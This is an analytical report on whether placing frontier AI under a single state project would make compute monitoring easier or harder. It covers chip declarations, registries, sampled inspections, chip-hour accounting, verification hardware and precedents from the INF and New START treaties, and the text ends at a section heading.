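# Whether consolidating frontier AI into a state project makes compute monitoring easier or harder

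## What a state AI project would change and what monitors need to know

Compute monitoring means checking how many AI chips a country has, where they are and what work they do. Frontier AI systems, the most capable ones, need thousands of specialized chips running for months in large data centers. Many proposals to regulate AI or limit it by treaty start with these chips because they are physical goods that can be counted. Private companies now do most frontier development. Consolidation would replace them with a state project, a single national effort that a government owns or commands.

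People who study monitoring disagree about whether consolidation would make it easier. Some think it would, because chips are simpler to declare and inspect when they sit in a few known data centers under one accountable government. Others think it would make monitoring harder, because a state that holds the chips can leave some unreported, build hidden sites and invoke blanket secrecy against foreign inspectors. These views can both be right, since they concern different parts of the monitor's job, and the overall effect depends largely on which part a violator would exploit.

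### Four meanings of consolidation

Consolidation can change who owns the chips, where they are, who commands them and how secret they are. The Manhattan Project, which has become the standard comparison, combined state ownership, dedicated sites, military command and secrecy. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, notes that a US congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI in 2024, and that the US energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" the following year. The four changes can happen separately, though the comparison makes it easy to assume that they always come together.

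Public ownership need not concentrate chips or increase secrecy. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) propose that the United States turn the two leading AI companies into public agencies if they fail financially. Research would be run like a national laboratory, and computing like a water or power utility under local or regional ownership. The models would be open to public scrutiny. Public bodies would own everything under this plan, but the chips would stay scattered and secrecy would fall. Public ownership could also be partial. According to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, floated the idea of leading AI companies giving five percent of their equity to US sovereign funds. A stake of that size would not move chips or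 make facilities classified.

A government can gain control over frontier AI without owning it. One of the writers of *Soft nationalization*, an essay on how Washington might gain influence over AI laboratories, made this point in a discussion of the essay: "ownership of frontier AI is not the same as control of frontier AI". In June 2026 the US government directed a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, a model that Anthropic had judged ready for release, after officials came to believe that someone had found a way around its safeguards. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats the episode as a dispute over authority, and Anthropic remained a private company throughout.

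An AI project can also be secret without being owned by the state. The Cairo Review recounts that Anthropic had brought its Claude models into classified government environments before its dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 over military uses. Privately owned defense contractors have long employed cleared staff and worked in rooms that outsiders may not enter.

Location is the least political of the four. Frontier laboratories depend on a handful of large cloud providers, and if several of them rent from the same provider, chips used by rival companies can end up on one campus without any government action. A state could also take over every frontier developer but leave the chips where they were, using distributed training to link distant data centers and train a single model. For on-site inspectors, where the chips are may well matter more than who owns them.

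Whether a state project would be easier to monitor depends on the kind of project. A publicly owned utility with open records would pose almost the opposite problems from a classified program run by private contractors, and only the utility would count as nationalization in the ordinary sense.

### What a monitor has to establish

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, divides the monitor's job into checking declared and undeclared uses of large-scale compute. For declared uses, the monitor checks that the developer produced its AI models and their outputs as it claims, and that the declared models, data and code have the properties the rules require. For undeclared uses, the monitor checks that known data centers have no unexplained activity, and that there are no hidden data centers or large scattered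 collections of chips.

A monitor who starts from a declaration must check that the declared chips exist and are at their declared locations, that they are used as declared, and that no chips or sites are missing from the declaration. The first two checks test whether the declaration is correct, and the third tests whether it is complete.

These tasks require different methods. Suppose a developer declares 50,000 chips in a named building and reports that they answer customers' requests. An inspector can confirm that the chips are there by counting the racks and sampling serial numbers. Checking what the chips do is harder, because a cluster that serves customers by day could train an undeclared model at night. Baker and colleagues suggest using devices that intercept the data passing between chips, or sensors that measure power draw, so that the monitor can compare the total amount of computing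 with the sum of the reported jobs. Checking that the declaration is complete is harder still, because the monitor doesn't know where any undeclared chips would be. It has to compare chip production records with the chips declared, or rely on intelligence and whistleblowers.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. The three hardware layers are security features inside the chips, taps on the network between them, and sensors such as power meters. The three human layers are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues judge that a determined party could probably get around the hardware layers until much more research is done, while the human layers could offer some assurance with relatively little preparation. If monitoring had to begin soon, it would therefore rely on employees and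 intelligence agencies. Consolidation matters here because how freely employees talk depends heavily on whom they work for.

The RAND paper deals with thousands of chips used for several months, so a monitor does not need to find every stray server. A few hundred missing chips would be a bookkeeping problem, but a missing stock large enough for a frontier training run would be a violation worth hiding. Consolidation might make a violation of that size easier or harder to catch.

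### Domestic regulators and foreign monitors

These effects depend on who is monitoring. A domestic regulator has legal authority over developers in its own country. In 2023, for example, the Biden administration used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require developers of powerful models to report safety-test results and information about large computing clusters. A company that refuses such a demand faces its own government in court. The regulator typically worries about a firm that cuts corners, and the state as a whole supports the regulator.

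A foreign monitor, whether a rival state or an international body, has only the access that an agreement grants it, plus whatever it can learn without consent, for example from satellites and intercepted signals. It also has to worry that the government itself may break the rules. Baker and colleagues therefore consider a method internationally effective only if it works against a state determined to conceal its violations.

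Consolidation affects the domestic regulator and the foreign monitor differently. The regulator would be supervising part of its own government, which may make information easier to request but bad findings harder to publish. When companies hold the chips, their interests can differ from their government's, and a government that has signed an agreement may expose a company that endangers it. The foreign monitor loses this possible source of information under a state project, because the government that signed the agreement also runs the project suspected of violating it.

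A state project would also make refusals to cooperate harder to interpret. Baker and colleagues point out that in nuclear non-proliferation, inspectors can presume that a party that won't cooperate is hiding a violation, and an AI agreement could make non-cooperation a breach in its own right. But any government guards its military computing, so a state project could give more ordinary reasons for refusing, some of them genuine. Because such refusals would be routine, they would be somewhat weaker evidence of a violation.

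### The same country and the same chips

Whether consolidation makes compute monitoring easier or harder depends on the alternative. A state project looks much easier to monitor than companies that nobody regulates, and much harder than companies that open every server room on request. The fair comparison is between one state project and several regulated companies in the same country with the same chips. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) similarly allows that the alternative to a single project might be several well-regulated ones, though it covers a much wider set of concerns and finds the overall balance very unclear.

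Holding the number of chips constant separates the effect of consolidation from the effect of growth. A state project might also buy more chips, which would mean more to monitor, but private companies could grow just as fast.

A government can build a secret data center even if private companies own the known sites, so the possibility of a hidden cluster is not by itself an argument against consolidation. Consolidation adds to this risk only if it makes a hidden site easier to staff or supply, or harder to notice, than it would be alongside a private industry. The added risk could be large or close to zero.

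### Why the weakest route counts

Suppose consolidation strengthens monitoring at declared sites and weakens it elsewhere. The two effects do not simply cancel out, because a deliberate violator can choose the type of site where detection is less likely. If the chance of detection is *p*<sub>d</sub> at a declared site and *p*<sub>u</sub> at an undeclared one, the chance of detecting that violator is min(*p*<sub>d</sub>, *p*<sub>u</sub>).

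The numbers below are invented, as an illustration only.

| Chance of detection | Several private companies | One state project |
|---|---|---|
| Violation at a declared site | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Violation at an undeclared site | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Deliberate violator, who takes the weaker route | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Careless violations, nine in ten at declared sites | 0.59 | 0.885 |

The chance of detection at declared sites is now 0.95, and the average across the two routes has risen from 0.55 to 0.625. But a deliberate violator would use an undeclared site, so their chance of being caught has fallen from one in two to less than one in three. Raising detection at declared sites from 0.95 to 1 would not help. In this example, monitoring a state project works as well as monitoring private companies only if the monitor can get detection at undeclared sites back to 0.5.

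Extra checks on the same route make detection more likely, since a violator has to evade all of them. If two independent methods each have a 0.3 chance of exposing a hidden site, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.51. A second source of evidence about hidden sites would therefore reverse the loss shown in the table, while a second inspection team at the declared sites would not help catch this violator. The calculation assumes that the methods are independent. If both rely on the same frightened employees, the second adds much less.

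The secret government program complicates the left-hand column, because the 0.50 for undeclared sites has to cover every way the country could break the agreement, including a hidden state cluster beside the private industry. If such a cluster would face only a 0.35 chance of detection, then 0.35 is the true strength of the private arrangement, and consolidation lowers the chance of detection by 0.05, not the 0.20 it seemed to. If the figure is 0.30, consolidation does not lower the chance of catching a state that cheats deliberately. The chance of detecting a hidden state cluster may be the most important number for a foreign monitor, and it is about the hardest to estimate.

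The rule also assumes that both routes are open and worth about the same to the violator, but a hidden data center is expensive and slow to build. Suppose that a violator loses 10 units if caught, and that a violation brings 8 at a declared site but only 2 at a hidden one, after building costs. Under private companies, the violator cheats at a declared site because the expected gain is 8 − 6 = 2. Under the state project, the violator expects a loss at both the declared site (8 − 9.5 = −1.5) and the hidden one (2 − 3 = −1). Consolidation has deterred the violation, even though the lowest chance of detection fell. If the hidden site were worth 4 instead of 2, the violator would use it and accept the 0.3 risk of detection. The weakest-route rule is therefore safest when the violator is a rich state that can afford concealment.

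Careless violations need a different calculation because nobody chooses a route. A team that runs a training job past a reporting threshold to meet a deadline does so on the machines it already has. An opportunist likewise takes whatever opening turns up and doesn't plan a hidden site. The relevant figure is an average weighted by where such violations happen, and most will happen at declared sites, because most chips and staff are there. If nine in ten happen there, the example gives 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.59 under private companies and 0.885 under the state project. These violations matter in practice. Baker and colleagues cite reports of leading AI companies falling short of safety commitments and rushing out products, which they blame on competitive pressure that affects even well-meaning developers.

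Consolidation therefore looks good to a domestic regulator worried about sloppiness but bad to a foreign monitor worried about a determined government, even though both are using the same numbers.

### Where consolidation stands in December 2026

Neither the United States nor China has a state project. In both countries the government has moved further on command than on ownership.

Discussion of government ownership of AI companies picked up in the United States in mid-2026. In June, Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute) described reports of preliminary talks between senior officials and companies including OpenAI and Anthropic about federal shareholdings or profit-sharing. It also described Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal that the government own half of the large AI companies. Thierer opposes all of these, from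 outright ownership ("hard" nationalization) to equity stakes ("soft"), arguing that officials would end up choosing which firms and technical approaches survive. Thierer prefers broad taxes or generally applicable regulation. Mike Masnick's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (Techdirt, 2026) also attacked the idea, calling it hypocritical for a party that campaigns against socialism.

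Supporters of public ownership want very different things from it. Schneier and Sanders want openness. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, published at the end of October, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that should not be left to oligarchs. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization" in connection with artificial superintelligence, which The Cairo Review reads as contingency planning. For monitoring, the motive may matter as much as the legal form, because a government that took over the laboratories because it saw their product as a weapon would be unlikely to run them like an ordinary public utility.

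Washington's actual measures are looser. An executive order in June 2026 rejected licensing for frontier models and set up a voluntary process for laboratories to give the government 30 days of access before release, under classified testing arrangements. On September 29, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026) describes as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies over regulating them. The order in that headline replaces the term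 "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

The new vocabulary explains the name of the "Super Intelligence Force", which sounds more like a state project than it is. Trump announced it on October 4 as a task force to coordinate federal AI policy, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and reporting to the president and the White House chief of staff (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). At its first official meeting, on October 15, it adopted a charter that started a 120-day window, ending in mid-February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology. Members discussed no new laws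 or rules at the meeting (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, is to build a system for laboratories to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Officials would learn more from it about what goes wrong with models, but little about how many chips exist or where they are.

The Cairo Review expects the United States to move in stages: more visibility, then government conditions on certain training runs and releases, then classified development and state direction of computing capacity, with outright nationalization only after a crisis. The triggers it lists include a major training run that officials learn of too late or cannot evaluate for themselves. If that is right, poor monitoring could help bring about a state project, and a government that could monitor private data centers well would have less reason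 to take them over.

The same article describes a different arrangement in China, which it calls state steering. Beijing can shape what AI companies do through security reviews, model registration, procurement, partnerships with state-owned firms and the allocation of compute, so it has less need to take them over. A takeover could also drive away the people who make China's leading laboratories valuable, since those laboratories depend on scarce engineers, commercial customers and open research networks. A law passed in 2025 reaffirmed the place of private firms in the economy. Because the Chinese government already has so much control, a formal state project would change less there than in the United States, and a foreign monitor who waited for a change of ownership as the warning sign could miss most of what mattered.

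## Inspecting declared data centers: fewer sites and one responsible government

The case for consolidation is strongest at declared sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that a country makes verification easier by gathering its AI chips into fewer facilities, because each facility needs its own security and monitoring. They add that the benefit comes mainly from where the chips are, not from who owns or uses them. A state project therefore helps inspectors mainly to the extent that it moves chips into fewer facilities.

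Scher and Thiergart's low-tech version of inspection needs physical access but no new technology. A country declares its data centers and lists the chips in them, and inspectors visit to check a random sample. Cameras and guarded gates then keep the chips in place. Checking what the chips compute is an additional step, and the methods for it are much less mature.

### Declaration and registry

A declaration lists the data centers that house AI chips and the number and type of chips in each. With private companies, it isn't always obvious who should write it. Nvidia sells some chips directly and others through server builders, distributors and a diffuse network of resellers. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, conclude that tracing every chip's full paper trail through this network is infeasible, partly because liability is hard to establish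 after a resale. The building may belong to one firm, the servers to another and the workload to a third. A cluster can go undeclared because the landlord and the tenant each assume the other has reported it.

A state project would produce one declaration, and one office would be responsible for any mistakes in it. A government could get much of this advantage without a state project by passing a law that requires a common declaration form and makes the operator of each building responsible for everything inside.

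The registry then identifies each chip and records its location. The United States has no such registry for exported chips. Avellar and Grunewald explain that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export controls, has records of cumulative shipments, but these do not show which chips are in a building today. Its ordinary record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. Only a special class of approved foreign data centers must keep such logs and report twice a year.

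A registry also needs constant updating because chips fail. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, an operator with a million chips would replace 4,500 a year, and each replacement would be a legitimate reason for a listed chip to be missing from its rack. Inspectors can reconcile these replacements more easily when there is one operator, one repair process and one set of records than when there are a dozen of each.

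### Visits and random counts

Avellar and Grunewald propose that the operator begin an on-site inspection by handing over an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, shipping and receiving logs, and the names of the staff who will accompany the inspectors. The inspectors would then compare the totals with the registry, check the serial numbers of a random sample, photograph the equipment and write up any discrepancies.

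Inspectors should also check that the machines work. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors alleged that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro had conspired to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for equipment that had already left. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking credentials on arrival and testing that equipment runs. Verifying a powered-on chip's identity cryptographically would be a stronger check.

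With fewer sites, the same inspectors could return often enough to know the buildings and the people, which would make a visit harder to stage. But a state has far more resources for staging one than the three smugglers in the Super Micro case did. That case also reached a court because a government wanted to expose the deception. If the government itself ran the data center, a foreign monitor could not count on its prosecutors to expose a deception there.

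For a given number of random visits, a monitor is much more likely to discover missing chips if a country has fewer sites. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) compares such inspections to drawing from an urn without replacement, and notes that the same mathematics underlies the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections. Suppose a country declares 200 sites, chips are missing from 2 of them, and a monitor may make 20 visits a year. The chance that the monitor misses both is (180/200) × (179/199), or about 0.81, so the chance of finding at least one is about 19%. To reach 95%, the monitor would have to visit 155 of the 200 sites. If the country kept the same chips at 10 sites, the monitor could use its 20 visits to inspect every site twice.

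Inspectors can also miss a violation when they visit a site. The table below shows what happens if each visit to a violating site has only a 70% chance of exposing the violation, independently of other visits. In this example, the violation is at 2 of the 200 sites or at 1 of the 10.

| | 200 sites | 10 sites |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage from 20 visits a year | One site in ten | Every site, twice |
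| Chance of finding the violation, if visits never fail | 19% | 100% |
| Chance of finding it, if a visit succeeds seven times in ten | 14% | 91% |
| Random chip checks to detect 1% missing nationwide, with 95% confidence | About 300 | About 300 |
| Random chip checks to detect 1% missing at any given site, for all sites | About 60,000 | About 3,000 |

Consolidation makes almost no difference to the number of random checks needed to verify a nationwide chip count. If 1% of the listed chips are missing, each check has a 99% chance of picking a chip that is present. The chance of finding at least one missing chip in *n* checks is therefore 1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>, which passes 95% at 299 checks. The size of the stock hardly changes this, since 294 checks are enough for 10,000 chips and 299 are enough for a million.

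Consolidation makes inspection easier by reducing the number of buildings inspectors must visit. Three hundred chips drawn at random from 200 equal sites would be spread over more than 150 buildings, and inspectors would need permission, transport and escorts for each. The same sample from 10 sites would take 10 trips. Clearing every site separately also takes less work when there are fewer sites, because each one needs roughly 300 checks.

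A 1% tolerance may be too loose for a large stock, because 1% of a million chips is 10,000, enough for a serious training run. Ruling out a gap of 1,000 chips would take about 3,000 checks, whether the chips belong to a ministry or to six companies. These checks cannot reveal chips the country never declared.

### Seals, cameras and repeat visits

A chip count is valid only for the day of the visit. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping it current with cameras pointed at the chips and joint monitoring of the gates where equipment enters and leaves. Nuclear inspectors already use similar tools. The International Atomic Energy Agency houses its cameras in containers that reveal tampering, and Avellar and Grunewald describe a system that combines cameras with laser scanners to detect movement around guarded items.

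The cost of such equipment and staff rises with the number of sites. If, hypothetically, a permanent team needed 20 people per site, 200 sites would require 4,000 inspectors and 10 sites would require 200. A permanent presence is a realistic demand only in the smaller system. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) think ongoing physical access to the chips is likely necessary at first, so their draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would gather chips into monitored facilities.

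Concentration also provides a fallback if the other checks leave doubts, which is to shut the facility down. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that an operator can cut the power to every chip in a facility from a single point. Inspectors can confirm that a building is switched off far more easily than they can confirm that it is running only permitted work. Koopmanschap and Barten consider violations inside declared, monitored facilities a solvable problem, unlike the search for hidden facilities.

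Repeat visits guard against an operator moving chips from a site that inspectors have counted to one they have not. Serial numbers help, but the Super Micro allegations show why a serial-number label is weak evidence. A monitor could count the chips at 10 sites on the same day, but doing this at 200 sites would take a very large number of inspectors.

Remote methods could reduce the advantage of having fewer sites to inspect. Avellar and Grunewald propose asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours, so that inspectors need not travel. They also describe measuring how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a server at a known location, which shows how far away the chip could be at most. The network of servers might cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year and would serve 200 sites about as well as 10. But an operator can distort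 the delays, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could protect their secret keys from a capable state. They estimated in 2024 that sufficiently secure chips were at least two years away. Until monitors can trust these methods against a government, having fewer sites will save them a lot of work.

### Checking what the chips compute

Inspectors who have found every listed chip still don't know what the chips are doing. One approach is to account for the chips' time. The operator keeps a record of every job, the monitor verifies as much of the record as possible, and the operator has to show that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a violation.

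Suppose a country has 100,000 chips, which provide 216 million chip-hours over 90 days. If the monitor can verify 95% of those hours, 10.8 million remain unverified, equivalent to 5,000 chips running continuously for the full 90 days. That is large-scale use by the standard of Baker and colleagues, so even a 5% remainder could conceal a violation.

Consolidation gives the whole country a single record, so a developer can't hide a large job by dividing it among several cloud companies. But it also makes unexplained chip time more dangerous. If ten companies each had 10,000 chips and 5% of their chip time was unexplained, each could hide only 500 chips' worth of work, and a larger violation would require rivals to conspire. A state project with the same chips could pool all 5,000 chips' worth with a single order. A monitor should therefore allow a state project a smaller unexplained share than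 it would allow competing companies with the same total number of chips.

Another advantage of private cloud companies is that they already log chip-hours, chip types, power draw and network use, largely for billing and for running their services (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Governments could use these records now, though they don't extend across providers or cover companies that run their own machines. Customers also keep their own books, which may conflict with a false invoice. A state project that served only itself would have fewer outside parties whose records could be compared with its own.

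A monitor can check whether a declared job took place by repeating part of it. The operator stores the code, data and intermediate states, and commits to them by handing over hashes, short fingerprints that would no longer match if someone altered the files. The monitor picks segments at random, and a computing cluster that both sides trust reruns them. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a version in which a client audits a provider's training or inference (running a finished model) inside a protected computing environment. This method splits the work into blocks that the client can check independently and in parallel. The results need to match only within a small tolerance, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware.

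Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose collecting the evidence at the data center's external connections. Their device would hash all traffic in and out, and the monitor could later demand the underlying data for any hash and have a secure facility check it. This should make the results of an undeclared job hard to smuggle out through the monitored cables, though it would not directly stop the job. The sampling arithmetic is the same as for missing chips. According to the paper, 3,200 random challenges detect misreporting of 0.1% of records with 96% confidence, whatever the total volume of traffic.

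So a state project would not greatly reduce the number of jobs to repeat, but it would reduce the variety of software and equipment that the trusted cluster has to reproduce. A single operator would also not have to worry about verification leaking its code to a domestic competitor. Scher and Thiergart warn that building even one such cluster could take years, because each side would need confidence that nobody along the supply chain had planted a weakness in the hardware. Repeating jobs also exposes code and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In some futures Scher and Thiergart consider, a government might guard the code and weights as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons, and could refuse access on security grounds.

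Sensors would reveal less but also provide weaker evidence. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* (2026) examines a case where the operator controls its machines' workload, number formats, clock speeds and idle states, while the monitor sees only total electricity use. A power meter alone cannot confirm that the declared work ran. Ansari adds that power data alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation or molecular dynamics. Software that also uses network and processor measurements has identified AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative settings, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work.

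Running military work alongside AI training is a serious problem for the argument that a state project is simple to inspect. A government that controlled frontier AI might well run intelligence analysis, weapons simulations and model training in the same data centers. Counting the chips would be no harder, but the monitor would have to tell permitted secret work from forbidden secret work. Scher and Thiergart advise against putting AI data centers in sensitive military facilities for this reason.

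They also suggest ways to limit what inspectors need to see. Inspectors could briefly review a model's code while it answers harmless questions and record the power draw. When the model later handled classified material, they would check only whether the power readings still matched. Another option is to divide the chips into groups of about 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Each group could still answer users' text requests, because text takes up little data, but training a large model across many groups would be very slow. Inspectors could verify the wiring with visits and cameras, without reading the code. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the more promising methods if verification has to start soon, though the limits would also hamper some permitted work, such as processing video. A state project with a few standardized sites would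 suit this method if the government was willing to give up training there.

### One accountable government

Supporters of consolidation also expect a single government to be easier to hold to a rule than a group of companies. Companies lobby against rules, and they can also move computing work to another provider or country or redesign products around a limit. Baker and colleagues cite reporting that technology lobbyists reversed a push for regulation in the US Congress by arguing that strict safety rules would give China the lead. After the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia sold Chinese customers modified versions, the A800 and H800, whose slower connections between chips kept them under the threshold. The US government closed that gap a year later.

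A state project would remove much of AI developers' commercial motive for such maneuvers. It might not include the companies that design chips, so if a rule defined AI chips by their performance, those companies could still design products to fall just below the threshold.

A foreign monitor, though, can already hold one government accountable when the industry is private. Baker and colleagues describe the inspected party to an international agreement as a government that may constrain the companies in its territory. If one of those companies breaks the rules, the other side will complain to that government. Consolidation gives the other side more assurance that the government can do what it promised. This would matter a lot in a country whose companies regularly defeat regulation, but much less in China, where the state can already direct its companies.

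Consolidation might help a domestic regulator less than it seems, because a ministry that turns away an inspector may have the head of government's support.

### What the missile treaties show

States have opened their own weapons to foreign inspectors on a large scale. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in force from June 1988, required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. They destroyed 2,692 in three years. The treaty began with a declaration and a baseline count, as a chip agreement might. According to a history published by the Federation of American Scientists, American teams made 114 inspections in the first 60 days, covering 129 Soviet sites from missile bases to repair shops. Soviet teams made 31 at American facilities.

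After the baseline inspections, each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five. A tally from the Federation of American Scientists shows that each side had made 105 of these inspections by June 1994, the full number the treaty had allowed by then. Counting every type of inspection, the Americans had made 749 and the Soviets and Russians 554.

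Both countries also accepted permanent foreign teams at the gates of missile plants, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. The Utah plant belonged to a private contractor, Hercules, so continuous inspection worked at a company's factory as well as a state one. This supports Scher and Thiergart's view that ownership is secondary.

New START, the US-Russian treaty that limited long-range nuclear weapons from 2011, is the closest precedent for the claim that fewer sites help. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START and Verification* (2011) reports that inspections covered 35 Russian sites, down from 70 across Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan under the earlier START I treaty. The annual quota fell from 28 inspections to 18, but Admiral Mike Mullen, then chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that there were almost twice as many inspections per facility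 as before. Because the quota fell along with the number of sites, visits per site rose only from 0.40 to 0.51 a year. The rate doubles to 0.80 if each of the ten more thorough inspections counts as two, because each collected data that had taken two visits under START I.

By October of the treaty's second year, American inspectors had used 14 of their 18 visits and Russian inspectors had used 12 of theirs, according to *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*, a US government tally. Both sides also gave every missile and heavy bomber a unique identifier and notified each other of movements.

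The physicist Ivan Oelrich, quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, explains that so few visits could be useful because their purpose was to catch lies in the data exchange, not to count the whole arsenal. If Russia had put extra warheads on 10% of its missiles, ten random inspections would have had about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one of those missiles. If it had put them on 20%, the chance would have been about 90%.

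The treaty also shows how a state can end inspections. The two governments agreed to halt them in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and inspections never resumed. Russia stopped supplying data in February 2023 after announcing that it was suspending the treaty. New START expired in February 2026, leaving the two countries with no bilateral limit on these weapons for the first time in decades (Lewis and Stein, 2026, *(Just Like) New START is Over*). The sites were few, declared and under a single government throughout, but this did not help once that government no longer wanted inspectors there.

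Chips are harder to monitor than missiles even when a government cooperates. Oelrich could accept uncertainty about 10% of the arsenal because he thought a difference that size would have no noticeable military effect. But 10% of a million chips is 100,000, enough for a very large data center. New START allowed each side 800 launchers in total, and missiles are large and kept at distinctive bases. Chips number in the millions, look like other computer parts from a distance and need regular replacement. Chip inspectors would also have to check how the chips are used, which missile inspectors did not have to do because the treaties limited the weapons themselves.

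Chips also have a large civilian market, which nuclear missiles never had. A state project might take over frontier training but leave cloud services, smaller developers and much of the inference in private hands. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a catalog by the research group Epoch AI in which the large sites identified so far hold only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. The catalog is incomplete by design, but it suggests that much of the hardware could remain outside a few large sites. A monitor could not ignore the smaller sites either. Scher and Thiergart expect that a determined state could split a training run for 100,000 chips across 20 data centers with 5,000 each, and they think it could easily afford a 30% cost penalty.

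Suppose the project in the earlier example takes over the chips at 60 of the 200 sites and moves them into 10, leaving 140 commercial sites. A monitor with 20 visits a year could inspect each project site once and use the other 10 visits on commercial sites. If 2 of the commercial sites are in violation, the chance of finding at least one is 14%, down from 19% before consolidation. Using all 20 visits on commercial sites would raise the chance to 27% but leave the state project uninspected. The government could solve this by requiring companies to move their chips into monitored buildings too, without taking ownership of them.

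## Accounting for every chip: whether state ownership lets chips go unreported

To find chips that a country left off its declaration, a monitor needs a separate estimate of how many chips the country ought to have. Chip accounting compares that estimate with the declaration:

missing chips = produced or acquired − exported − retired − declared

If a country made or bought 1,000,000 chips, exported 50,000, scrapped 30,000 and declared 900,000, then 20,000 are unaccounted for. They could be in a secret data center, in a warehouse or on a ship, or a clerk may have counted a delivery twice. The government then has to explain the gap.

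A similar calculation has already raised suspicions about one company. According to press reporting quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the Singaporean cloud provider Megaspeed has imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since its founding in 2023, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Some of the other 50,000 may have gone to China, though nobody has proved it. The comparison was possible because the import figure and the site count came from different sources. State ownership matters for chip accounting mainly because it can give the state control of all the figures.

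### Where each figure comes from

Nobody publishes a full count of the world's AI chips, so analysts estimate it from financial data. Epoch AI starts with Nvidia's reported revenue, which for data center computing came to $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. It splits that revenue among chip models and uses the price of each to estimate how many Nvidia sold. It then works out who bought them from company filings, capital spending and analysts' estimates of each customer's share.

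Customs records help track exports and imports because two governments record the same shipment. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. But customs codes are coarse, and Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* points out that they cannot on their own separate AI servers from cheap laptops.

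The number of chips retired is the least documented of the four figures. To estimate CoreWeave's chip stock, Epoch AI had to assume that in 2023 the large American cloud company retired about half the chips it had owned in 2022. The last figure, the number declared, will exist only once an agreement requires it.

A state project would remove some of this evidence, depending on how much of the supply chain the state controlled. If a government bought Nvidia chips through a secret budget, Nvidia would still book the revenue, so outsiders could still estimate its total sales. But they would lose evidence from the buyer, such as filings, spending figures and procurement notices. Such records can reveal purchases even in China. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records to identify at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips that universities and research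 institutions bought between July 2025 and January 2026. A secret budget would have hidden these purchases, though they account for only a tiny number of chips.

If the government also took over the company that designs the chips, the sales revenue would no longer be public either. If it owned the factories as well, every figure in the formula would come from the same government that wrote the declaration.

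Consolidation removes one source of error in tracking a country's chips. When private companies own the chips, a monitor has to work out how sales were divided among dozens of buyers, many of them small cloud companies that publish little. If one state project owned all the AI chips in the country, the monitor would need only the national total.

### What the global estimate measures

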